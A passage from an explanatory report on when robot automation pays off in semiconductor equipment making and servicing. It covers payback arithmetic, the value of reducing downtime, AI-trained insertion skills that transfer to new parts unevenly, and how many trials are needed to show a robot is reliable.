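If automating a job costs €500,000 and the robot saves €200 of labour each time, the investment pays for itself after 2,500 repetitions. A job that 1,000 etch chambers need every month reaches that number in two and a half months. A job done once on each of 130 scanners a year takes 19 years, by which time the model would be out of production.

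The robot saves more money if it gets a stopped machine running sooner. At the €2,000 a minute used earlier, an hour saved is worth €120,000, so a robot that saves an hour per job pays for itself after five jobs. Robots should therefore be easier to justify for repairs in customers' fabs than for assembly at the toolmaker's own plant, although a fab would also be less willing to let an unproven robot near a working scanner. Lam says that even for its etch tools, giving each machine its own cobot doesn't make economic sense, so Dextro moves around the fab.

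AI could reduce the initial cost, which may matter more for toolmaking than any gain in precision. Robot skills have often needed a separate simulation for each pair of parts, and *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) describes building these simulations as immense work. But Ma and colleagues trained one program on a simulated hexagonal peg and used it, unchanged, for eight real insertion tasks it had not been trained on, where it succeeded in 95% of attempts. If results like this extend to real machine parts, a toolmaker could use the same robot for hundreds of different jobs that each need doing only a few times.

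Ma and colleagues also found that such transfer is uneven. In simulation, a program trained on L-shaped holes succeeded with triangular ones 75% of the time, but one trained on triangular holes succeeded with L-shaped ones only 33% of the time. A toolmaker would therefore have to test the robot on each new part.

Proving that the robot is reliable also takes many repetitions. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are not enough, because a robot that fails 14% of the time would still get that result in about one of every 20 such tests. By the same arithmetic as for the redesigned seal, a robot needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. A job that 1,000 chambers need every month would provide that many attempts in three months, while a job done once a year on each of 130 scanners would take 23 years.

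A practice rig could shorten this greatly. At ten seconds an attempt, a robot could make 3,000 insertions in little more than eight hours. But the rig would have to reproduce the differences between real machines, including surprises like the frame at EquipCo that arrived without the right holes.
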